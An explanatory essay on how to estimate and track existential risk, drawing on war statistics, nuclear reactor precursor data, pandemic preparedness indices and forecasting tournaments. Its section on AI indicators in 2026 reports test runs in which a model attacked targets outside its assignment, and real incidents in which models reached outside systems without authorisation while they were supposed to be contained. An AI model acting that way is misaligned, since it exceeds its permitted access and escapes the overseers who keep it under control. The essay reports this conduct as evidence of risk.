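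University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes Clauset as saying that, statistically at least, efforts to create peace "have not changed the frequency of war". This is stronger than his test supports. The chapter makes the more careful claim that the efforts have not yet changed the statistics enough for anyone to tell whether they are working. Clauset thinks the data exclude a dramatic change but not a smaller one, and he accepts that a change is hard to detect with so few large wars. He told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought and where, might reveal a change sooner.

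The result also depends on the question. Clauset asked how often a calm like this would appear anywhere in the record, but one could instead compare the periods before and after 1940. If large wars were equally likely in every year, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 would fall in the last 64 years is about 10 percent. That is more suggestive of a decline than 62 percent, but it overstates the evidence because people chose 1940 as the dividing line after they knew when the wars had happened.

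Later studies tried to find the dividing line from the data. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) used the same dataset, modelled the full range of war sizes and found that 1950 was the most likely turning point. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the turning point could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for several changes and included civil wars. In one dataset they found a change just before the First World War and another just after the Second, with signs of others in the 1830s and 1990s. When they first tested their methods on artificial data, one method found three or more changes in over 60 percent of series that contained none, so they gave most weight to changes that a second method also found.

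Van Weezel's Bayesian analysis, *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), found a probability of at least 0.66 that the risk of dying in battle was lower after 1946 than before. The decline appears only if one divides deaths by world population. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that this adjustment nearly always produces a decline. Whether to adjust depends on the question. Deaths per person measure the danger to an individual, but even if that rate falls, a steady number of large wars may create as many chances for a nuclear war as before.

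The strongest challenge to Clauset concerns his data. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel note that for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, his dataset includes a war only if Britain or France recognised the states on both sides. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and makes the past look more peaceful than it was. They used a newer dataset of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and found a large fall in the rate of new wars after 1950. The evidence remained strong when they looked only at larger wars.

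This makes a real decline more likely than Clauset's test alone would suggest, but it does not show that the risk of an existential war has fallen. During the Cold War, there were fewer conventional wars, but nuclear arsenals grew far larger. Those arsenals have never been used in a war, so a count of past battles cannot measure what they would do.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

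Engineers face the same problem with software that must almost never fail. In a 1993 paper, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how anyone could show that such software was safe enough for uses such as flying an aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined the same question in another paper that year.

Suppose the target is at most one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years. The tests would also have to match the conditions of real use, and the old results might no longer apply after any change to the software.

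Littlewood and Strigini used a Bayesian argument to show how little a clean record supports. Someone with no useful prior information who has seen a system run for T hours without failing should give it only about even odds of running for another T hours. The gamma prior gives the same answer. The chance that the next T years will be quiet is

((b + T)/(b + 2T))^a,

which is one half if a is 1 and b is close to zero. Eighty quiet years would then justify even odds on another 80.

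Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy does not remove the need for such long tests. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours should almost never fail together if their failures are independent. But programs written by separate teams may share mistakes, they argued, and nobody could confirm independence at such low failure rates without the same impossible amount of testing. Multiple safeguards against a global catastrophe raise the same difficulty, since one crisis could disable several of them.

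Humanity is worse off than the engineers because it has no copies to test. It can learn more from near misses and other evidence besides a clean record, but a claim that the risk is extremely low would then rest mostly on that evidence.

### Can survivors learn from their own survival?

So far, the calculations have treated survival as ordinary evidence. But nobody could observe a record that included human extinction, so a record without it may seem to show nothing about how likely extinction was.

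In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this problem the anthropic shadow. They argued that people who estimate risks from the historical record will underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented observers from existing. Suppose large asteroids hit a certain kind of planet once every 10 million years on average, and nine in ten of these impacts would stop intelligent life from appearing. Observers on such planets would find traces only of the other tenth, or one impact per 100 million years, and would conclude that impacts were ten times rarer than they are.

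EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* lists several replies. One of them, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), accepts that some catastrophes could never appear in our past but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record.

A short calculation shows how that could be right. Write λ for the rate of impacts and q for the share that would prevent observers. The chance that no impact of this fatal kind happens in T years is

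e^(−qλT).

Given that, the chance of finding traces of k survivable impacts is proportional to

λ^k e^(−(1−q)λT).

Someone who uses only the second expression has to correct for the anthropic shadow. But the first expression also depends on λ, because observers are less likely to appear where impacts are frequent. The product of the two is proportional to λ^k e^(−λT), which is the standard likelihood for k impacts in T years, with no correction for the shadow. The missing impacts make λ look too low, but the observers' existence is evidence that λ is low, and the two effects cancel.

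The dispute is therefore about whether one's own existence counts as evidence. If people take it for granted, survival has a probability of one under every hypothesis, and they learn nothing from it. This is hard to accept for the period since 1945, because people were already alive when it began. Someone in 1945 could have predicted a 92 percent chance of 80 years without a catastrophe at an annual hazard of 0.1 percent, and a 45 percent chance at 1 percent. It would be odd to ignore that difference in 2025 only because nobody would have survived a catastrophe to observe it.

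Whether survival counts as evidence makes little practical difference for a record this short. Eighty years without a catastrophe favour the lower rate by about 2 to 1 if it counts, and favour neither rate if it doesn't. The question matters more for the much longer record of natural risk, where survival seems to be strong evidence that the risk is low.

### What a very long record can establish

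*Homo sapiens* has survived natural dangers for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this record to set two upper bounds on the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. They calculated how likely humanity's survival would be under different extinction rates and compared each result with a baseline where the rate is negligible. The tighter bound excludes rates that make survival at least ten times less likely than the baseline does, while the looser bound excludes only those that make it at least a million times less likely.

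| Record of survival | Length in years | Tighter bound per year | Looser bound per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The tighter bound, 2.3/T, comes from setting e^(−hT) to 0.1. This is the rule of three with 90% rather than 95% confidence. The figures for the genus are the least reliable, because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years. Ord's estimate implies a hazard rate about 25 times the loosest bound in the table.

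Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether an anthropic shadow could undermine these bounds. They assumed that after *Homo sapiens* appeared, people still had to become capable of studying their own past, perhaps by developing language or science, and that only people with this ability could ask the question. If gaining it took a single step that could happen at any time, the bounds changed by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step was.

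Species that became observers in a very dangerous world would have to do so quickly. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years and take a million years to become observers. The few that succeed would usually do so within about 1,000 years, because those that took longer would usually go extinct first. Their record of survival would therefore be short, unlike humanity's.

This argument fails if becoming an observer always takes a fixed time, such as 200,000 years, because every observer would then see a record at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible because some African communities made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

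Other evidence supports a low natural rate. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years on average. The highest estimated extinction rate for a typical mammal species is about one per 560,000 years. That rate is well below the looser bounds but slightly above the tightest one.

However, the bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined throughout the record, which excludes nuclear weapons because they have existed for only a tiny fraction of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. At those odds, if one in 1,000 nuclear wars would cause human extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was at least one in 3,000, over four times the loosest bound.

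The ancient record is more useful for natural dangers that modern life has made worse. Suppose someone claims that a natural disease now has a one in 1,000 chance each year of ending humanity. The old rate cannot have been above one in 14,000, so modern conditions, such as air travel, would have to have made the danger at least 14 times greater. One can then judge whether that increase is believable.

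An entirely new technology has no earlier rate to compare with. Its record starts when people first build it, and starts again if it changes enough to create new dangers. For a technology that has existed for five years without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the hazard rate of 0.6 a year, which is a 45 percent chance of catastrophe each year.

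## What can be measured before any catastrophe has happened?

Years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about a rare danger, so people who want to know whether risk is falling have to measure something that happens more often. They can study the steps that would lead to a disaster, count how often some of those steps have occurred, ask experts to score the world's defences, or test the safeguards.

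| Method | What people observe | How it becomes a risk figure | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | How often each step towards a disaster happens | Multiply the steps along each path, then add up the paths | The list of paths is complete, and analysts know how the steps affect one another |
| Precursor analysis | Near misses and broken safeguards | Estimate how likely each was to end in disaster, then add the estimates | People report near misses, and the next disaster will resemble them |
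| Expert scorecards | Opinions, laws, plans and equipment | Compare past scores with past outcomes | The scores measure what matters, and the next disaster will resemble past ones |
| Safeguard tests | The share of staged attacks or faults that a safeguard stops | Multiply the failure rate by the expected number of real attempts | Real attempts resemble the tests |

### Breaking a disaster into steps

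In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts start with an event that could lead to a disaster, such as a power cut at a nuclear plant. They draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard could either stop the disaster or fail, and give each branch a probability, using equipment records where they can.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years and has two backup generators, each with a 1 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year. Now suppose that in one power cut out of 1,000, a shared fault such as contaminated fuel stops both generators. The rate rises to about 0.00011 a year, 11 times higher. Each generator's failure rate rises only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, so records of single components would hardly reveal the increase.

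The same method can describe an accidental nuclear war as a series of steps: a false alarm occurs, leaders believe it, they launch, the other side retaliates, and the war destroys humanity's prospects. There are records of false alarms but no data on the last steps. If the estimates for three steps could each be wrong by a factor of three, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of 27. That figure also leaves out every path to war that the analysts did not think of.

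### Turning a near miss into a number

In a precursor event, the first steps toward a disaster actually happen, so analysts only have to estimate how likely the remaining steps were. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used precursors to estimate the risk of reactor core damage since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Core damage is far less serious than a global catastrophe.

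The law requires American nuclear plants to report safety failures and departures from their licensed design. Sattison (2004) adds in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that inspectors stationed at every plant can easily spot a missing report. For the programme's first study, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. When an event could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that core damage would have followed given what had already gone wrong. When they find broken equipment but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In both cases, the incident is generally a precursor if the result is at least one in a million,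 and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

The plant with two generators can illustrate both calculations, assuming that failures are independent and that losing all power always damages the core:

- Outside power fails while both generators are available. The conditional probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the event is a precursor.
- Outside power fails while one generator is under repair. The conditional probability is 0.01, so the event is a significant precursor.
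- One generator is broken for three months, but outside power never fails. The plant could expect 0.025 power cuts in that time, and the fault raises the chance of damage in each from 0.0001 to 0.01. The added probability is 0.025 × 0.0099, or about one in 4,000.

In each case the plant suffered no damage, but the danger differed by a factor of up to 100. Real calculations use a much more detailed model of the plant and allow for repairs. According to *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, analysts assign a failure that happened the probability that staff would not have recovered from it.

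Analysts can estimate a rate by adding up the probabilities for all the precursors in a period and dividing by the reactors' combined years of operation. Sattison reports an estimate of 0.0023 per reactor per year for 1969–79, based on 169 precursors.

### Five decades of near misses

The NRC lists every significant precursor since 1969. The last column below adds up the listed probabilities to give the expected number of core damage accidents from these events.

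| Period | Significant precursors | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–79 | 41 | 1.0 |
| 1980–89 | 12 | 0.044 |
| 1990–99 | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2000–23 | 1 | 0.006 |

The list leaves out Three Mile Island because that accident did damage the core. The near misses of 1969–79 imply about one accident, and one happened. This is encouraging, but one accident would also have been unsurprising if the expected number had been 0.3 or 3.

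Two events make up 70 percent of the total for that first period. In 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry in Alabama started a fire that disabled one reactor's entire emergency cooling system. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40 percent. In 1978, faulty instruments at Rancho Seco in California wrongly showed that a steam generator had enough water, so operators were slow to add more. That event had a 30 percent chance of ending in core damage.

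A few events account for most of the risk, so counting events can be misleading. Between the first two periods, the number of significant precursors fell by a factor of 3.4, while the expected number of accidents fell by a factor of 23.

Sattison reports that the estimated rate of severe core damage fell to 0.00016 per reactor per year in 1980–81, about a fourteenth of its earlier level, and attributes the fall to more reliable systems and added protection. But he warns against drawing overall trends from the programme's reports, because analysts kept changing their models and their rules for selecting events. The record is also incomplete, since in 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events as impractical to analyse.

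The NRC acknowledges that simple calculations may have exaggerated some events before 1992. It also acknowledges that early screening rules missed many failures of a single safety system, so the true number of precursors in the 1970s and 1980s was probably higher than recorded. It concludes that safety has improved significantly but treats the precursor data as only one piece of evidence. The fall from 41 significant precursors to one is probably too large for changes in method to explain, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

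The recent record is less clear. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors of all sizes from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period. Two earlier NRC reports give ten-year totals of 149 and 138. Within the latest decade, however, the rate shows no significant trend. Failures of emergency diesel generators have become more common, with 16 precursors in three years, which equals the record.

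The NRC takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that its oversight works. This is weak evidence, because two events account for about 65 percent of the decade's precursor risk. If the rate of such serious events had doubled from two to four a decade, the NRC would still have had a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer.

Even this limited success depends on conditions that global risks rarely meet. The United States has had around 100 similar reactors, a legal duty to report faults, and well-understood accident sequences. In contrast, governments may keep nuclear near misses secret for decades, and no one has an event tree for a new kind of weapon. Fewer reported near misses could mean that the world is safer or that people are reporting less.

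### Two public indices

The best-known scorecard is the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and nonprofit founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, has set it since 1947. Its experts judge how close humanity is to catastrophe and express this as minutes or seconds to midnight.

The Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and did not move during it, though the hazard rate must have jumped. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists then moved the clock back to 12 minutes in 1963, after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests. These settings make some sense if the clock tracks lasting conditions rather than sudden crises, but they mean that it does not track the hazard rate.

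The Doomsday Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and 89 seconds in 2025. No rule converts minutes into probabilities, so being more than 11 times closer to midnight does not mean the risk is 11 times higher. The clock now also covers climate change, biological threats and new technologies, so its position does not show which danger has grown. It may still be useful as a warning, but nobody can check its accuracy as a forecast.

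COVID-19 was a much better test of the Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index in October 2019. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, with 83.5.

Preparedness scores performed poorly in early tests. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher scores tended to have more reported COVID-19 deaths per person by July 2020 (correlation 0.31). Scores were also a poor guide to how quickly countries found their first case. Among countries that had found one by 20 February, the "most prepared" took a median of 26 days and the "least prepared" took 27. The risk of importing the virus from China predicted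 detection much better.

The comparison was unfair in several ways. Countries with good laboratories detect more of their deaths, and rich countries have more old people, who were far more likely to die. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the puzzle to these problems and to epidemics that began earlier in highly developed countries. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between index scores and deaths in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom also changed over time, from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021.

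In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for underreporting and age in 183 countries. To correct for underreporting, they used excess deaths, the number above what one would expect in normal times. To correct for age, they compared excess deaths with the number of people who would have died in each country if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the correction for age and −0.39 after it, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have fewer deaths relative to what their age structure would predict.

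*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) describes a similar reversal. Three hundred days after a country's first case, each extra 10 percent on the index was associated with 3 percent more reported deaths, but with about 10 percent fewer once the researchers adjusted for missing data and age.

The evidence is mixed. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation between countries. Ledesma and colleagues did not get the same result with estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

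The parts of the index most specific to pandemics were not the best predictors of deaths. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths, while emergency response operations had a correlation of only −0.03. The index may therefore have measured how rich and well governed a country was more than how ready it was for a pandemic.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports this interpretation. Across 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The relationship was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, and it was not statistically significant in most years. The researchers needed complete monthly death records, so their sample consists mostly of richer countries and provides less evidence about the poorest.

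Even if the index had done well on this test, it would not have provided a hazard rate, because it estimates how well a country would cope with an outbreak, not how often someone will release an engineered pathogen. A country could double its score on the index while the number of people able to make such a pathogen rose a hundredfold.

### AI indicators in late 2026

AI developers and governments use thresholds to decide when a system needs more protection. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. A risk threshold concerns the probability and severity of harm, while a capability threshold concerns what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. A risk threshold is closer to a hazard rate, but the 166 experts they surveyed in 2024 generally agreed that there is no reliable way to estimate the risk. Many also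 worried that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold.

During 2026, OpenAI's models moved up the company's own capability scale. In February, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. *Path to Astra*, published in September, placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level.

Developers' risk reports contain less clear-cut judgements. In its June report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups to do harm if it had no safeguards, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is more informative than a simple pass because it shows that a model can become more dangerous without crossing a threshold.

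In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in its own tests a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Astra, so the result doesn't show how often the public version would attack anyone.

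Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed several real incidents in which their models had reached outside systems without authorisation, often during tests that should have kept them contained. Developers paused some training and testing in response, which shows how worried they were but doesn't measure how large the risk was.

| Indicator | Direction in 2026 | What is missing |
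|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Up, with a first model at OpenAI's Critical level for cyber | How often anyone will misuse the capability, and how often safeguards will stop them |
| Developers' risk reports | Greater capability, but Anthropic's weapons threshold not crossed | A probability of harm, and an independent check |
| UK government tests | Up, from 6.3 to 29.2 percent of simulated runs | How often similar situations arise in real use with safeguards on |
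| Unauthorised access to real systems | Up, judging by disclosures | The number of chances for failure, the number of undisclosed cases, and the chance that each could have led to catastrophe |

These indicators mostly point towards greater danger, but none gives the annual chance of catastrophe. The incidents come closest, because one could treat them as precursors, as the NRC treats reactor faults. But nobody has a tested event tree that leads from an AI breaking into a computer system to an existential catastrophe. If there were ten incidents in a year and each had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to such a catastrophe, they would add about 0.001 to the cumulative hazard. If the chance were one in ten million, they would add a thousandth as much. We cannot tell from the incidents alone which figure is closer.

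A safeguard's test results have a similar problem. If a filter stops all 300 staged attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on its failure rate. But real attackers may look for a method the testers missed, and they can keep trying. At a 1 percent failure rate, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

### Safer systems, more failures

An indicator can also improve while the danger grows, because total risk depends on how often people use a technology as well as how safe each use is. If each action has a probability p of failure and people take N actions, the expected number of failures is pN.

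| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per action | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Ten times lower |
| Actions per year | 1 million | 30 million | Thirty times higher |
| Expected failures per year | 100 | 300 | Three times higher |

In this illustration, a company could report that its AI had become ten times safer per action while a government reported that failures had tripled, and both would be correct. To keep the number of failures constant, the company would have needed to make each action 30 times safer.

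The risk of catastrophe has tripled only if each failure is as likely to cause one as before. If one in 10,000 failures causes a catastrophe both before and after, the cumulative hazard for the year rises from 0.01 to 0.03. But a more capable system may cause worse failures. If one in 1,000 of the later failures causes a catastrophe, the hazard rises to 0.3, a thirtyfold increase. A useful indicator would therefore need to record the failure rate, the number of actions and the severity of failures.

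### Adding up the dangers

Even with a good measure of each danger, someone would have to combine them to estimate the total risk. If two dangers each have a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. If both would happen only in the same circumstances, such as a world war, the total could be as low as 10 percent.

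Interactions can also make the total risk higher than the separate figures suggest. For example, suppose two global catastrophes each have a 10 percent chance of happening in a century, and humanity could recover from either one but not from both together. The chance of both is 1 percent if they are independent, and 10 percent if the first always triggers the second. Someone who assessed each catastrophe separately would find no existential risk.

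Ord's 2024 review, *The Precipice Revisited*, illustrates the difficulty of measuring risk before a catastrophe. He concluded that climate risk had fallen, because projected emissions were lower and scientists had ruled out some of the more extreme estimates of how strongly the climate responds to emissions. He judged that nuclear risk had risen, with greater international tension, a possible new arms race and a collapse in funding for work to reduce the danger. Pandemic risk had changed in both directions, since COVID-19 exposed weaknesses but also sped up progress on vaccines and protective technology. The changes in AI risk were also mixed. Language models had replaced game-playing and other reward-trained agents as the leading systems, technology companies were racing harder, and governments had begun to take the risk seriously.

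Counting how many risks rose and how many fell does not show whether overall risk increased. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk over the next century at about one in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in ten for AI. If the climate risk has since halved and the nuclear risk has doubled, the two changes together add only 0.05 percentage points. A rise in the AI risk from 10 to 11 percent would be much smaller proportionally but would add 20 times as much.

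The total risk therefore depends mostly on AI and pandemics, the two dangers whose direction Ord found hardest to judge. These may also depend on the other dangers. Rising tension between nuclear powers could make it harder for them to agree on AI safety or share information about an outbreak, so a seemingly small change in nuclear risk could matter more through its effects on AI and pandemic risk.

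## Can forecasts show whether the risk is falling?

Researchers have also asked forecasters to estimate the total risk directly, instead of measuring each danger and adding them up. A forecast for one date gives only the total risk up to that date, while forecasts for several dates also show when the forecaster expects the danger to be greatest.

### From forecasts to a hazard curve

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of a catastrophe by each of two dates, t₁ and t₂. Subtracting each chance from 1 gives the chances of survival, S(t₁) and S(t₂). If the hazard rate between the two dates averages h, then

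S(t₂) = S(t₁) × e^(−h(t₂ − t₁)).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

h = [ln S(t₁) − ln S(t₂)]/(t₂ − t₁).

For example, a forecaster might give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within 20 years and a 15 percent chance within 70 years. The average rate is then 0.53 percent a year for the first 20 years and 0.11 percent a year for the next 50. The cumulative probability keeps growing, but the forecaster expects the average annual rate to fall by almost four-fifths.

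### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 169 participants in a post written with the institute. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed groups. Finally, they saw what other groups had concluded. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the institute offered prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy.

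The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, which also includes outcomes such as a permanent dystopia with billions of people. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, including the totals from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The expert figures for AI come only from AI experts.

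| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

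Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if AGI arrives by 2070, while AI experts put it at 6 percent. Without that assumption, the same people had put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.225 percent and 2 percent. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI would arrive by 2070.

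### Do the forecasts imply a peak?

The next table applies the formula to the median forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each period runs from the start of 2023 to the end of the year named, and all rates are percentages per year.

| Forecast | 2023–30 | 2031–50 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe from any cause | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Superforecasters, extinction from any cause | 0.0013 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
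| Superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.0013 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| AI experts, AI catastrophe | 0.044 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.00001 | 0.0015 | 0.0070 |
| AI experts, AI extinction | 0.0025 | 0.054 | 0.039 |

In five of the six rows, the rate rises and then falls. The rise is usually large, but the fall is never more than about a third, and for extinction from any cause the rate barely falls. Superforecasters' rate for AI extinction keeps rising, to nearly five times its 2031–50 level. None of the rows comes close to existential security, because even these small rates would add up if they lasted.

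The clearest forecast decline is in the risk from engineered pathogens. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) converts forecasts of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity into annual rates. The experts' rate rises from 0.18 to 0.35 percent a year, then falls to 0.05 percent after 2050. The superforecasters' rate hardly changes, from 0.04 to 0.06 and then 0.05 percent. Clancy calls this weak evidence because most of the changes are small compared with the spread of opinion and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity.

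Natural dangers such as asteroid impacts provide a check on the method, since their hazard should hardly change in a century. The superforecasters' medians for natural extinction imply a nearly constant rate of about 0.00005 percent a year, as expected, but their medians for natural catastrophe imply a rate that doubles, from about 0.0003 to 0.0007 percent. Since the method can produce a doubling where there is probably none, a fall of a third may not mean much either.

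One possible cause is that the median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 come from different people. In this illustration, three people forecast the chance of catastrophe within 20, 40 and 60 years.

| Forecaster | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 4.5% | 8% |
| B | 4% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| C | 5% | 7% | 8.5% |
| Median | 4% | 4.5% | 8% |

All three forecasters expect a lower hazard in the last 20 years than in the 20 years before, but the medians of their forecasts imply one about seven times higher. To avoid this contradiction, researchers should calculate a hazard curve for each forecaster before looking for the typical shape.

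### How the early forecasts turned out

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for experts.

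Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and their accuracy was almost identical over all the resolved questions, so this result gives little reason to trust the experts more about AI risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

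The institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of the risks by 2100. Accuracy on four AI questions is also weak evidence that someone is right about extinction, because a person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it will be.

### The forecasts of 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its members may still be underestimating AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in April and May about the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the best AI could complete 80 percent of the time. The median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a model had already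 reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

Experts surveyed in May and June estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI under different assumptions about AI progress, using the same 10 percent threshold as in 2022. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates, and the last three columns show them as average hazard rates.

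| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rate to 2030 | Rate 2031–50 | Rate 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% a year | 0.05% a year | 0.02% a year |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% a year | 0.21% a year | 0.11% a year |

Rapid progress makes the danger both greater and earlier. The rate is already near its peak before 2031 and halves after 2050. The warning about medians applies here too, but both scenarios imply a larger proportional fall than any row of the 2022 table.

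The median expert also attributes more of the risk of global catastrophe by 2100 to AI if progress is rapid (about two-thirds) than if it is slow (roughly 30 percent).

In 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent. In 2026, the median expert put it at 10 percent even if progress is rapid. These figures don't establish that the risk fell, because different people answered different questions and the later forecast covered four fewer years.

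### Why a forecast can fall when the risk does not

A forecast for a fixed date falls automatically as the date approaches. If the hazard rate is always 0.2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2100 is 14.4 percent at the start of 2023, 12.7 percent at the start of 2033 and 7.3 percent at the start of 2063. The superforecasters' figures imply that their 9 percent forecast for 2100 should drop to about 5.4 percent by the end of 2050 if nothing surprising happens. A forecast of 5.4 percent then would only match what they expected in 2022.

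New information can also change a forecast while the danger stays the same. If scientists discovered that a pathogen had always been less deadly than people thought, forecasts would fall because the earlier ones had been too high.

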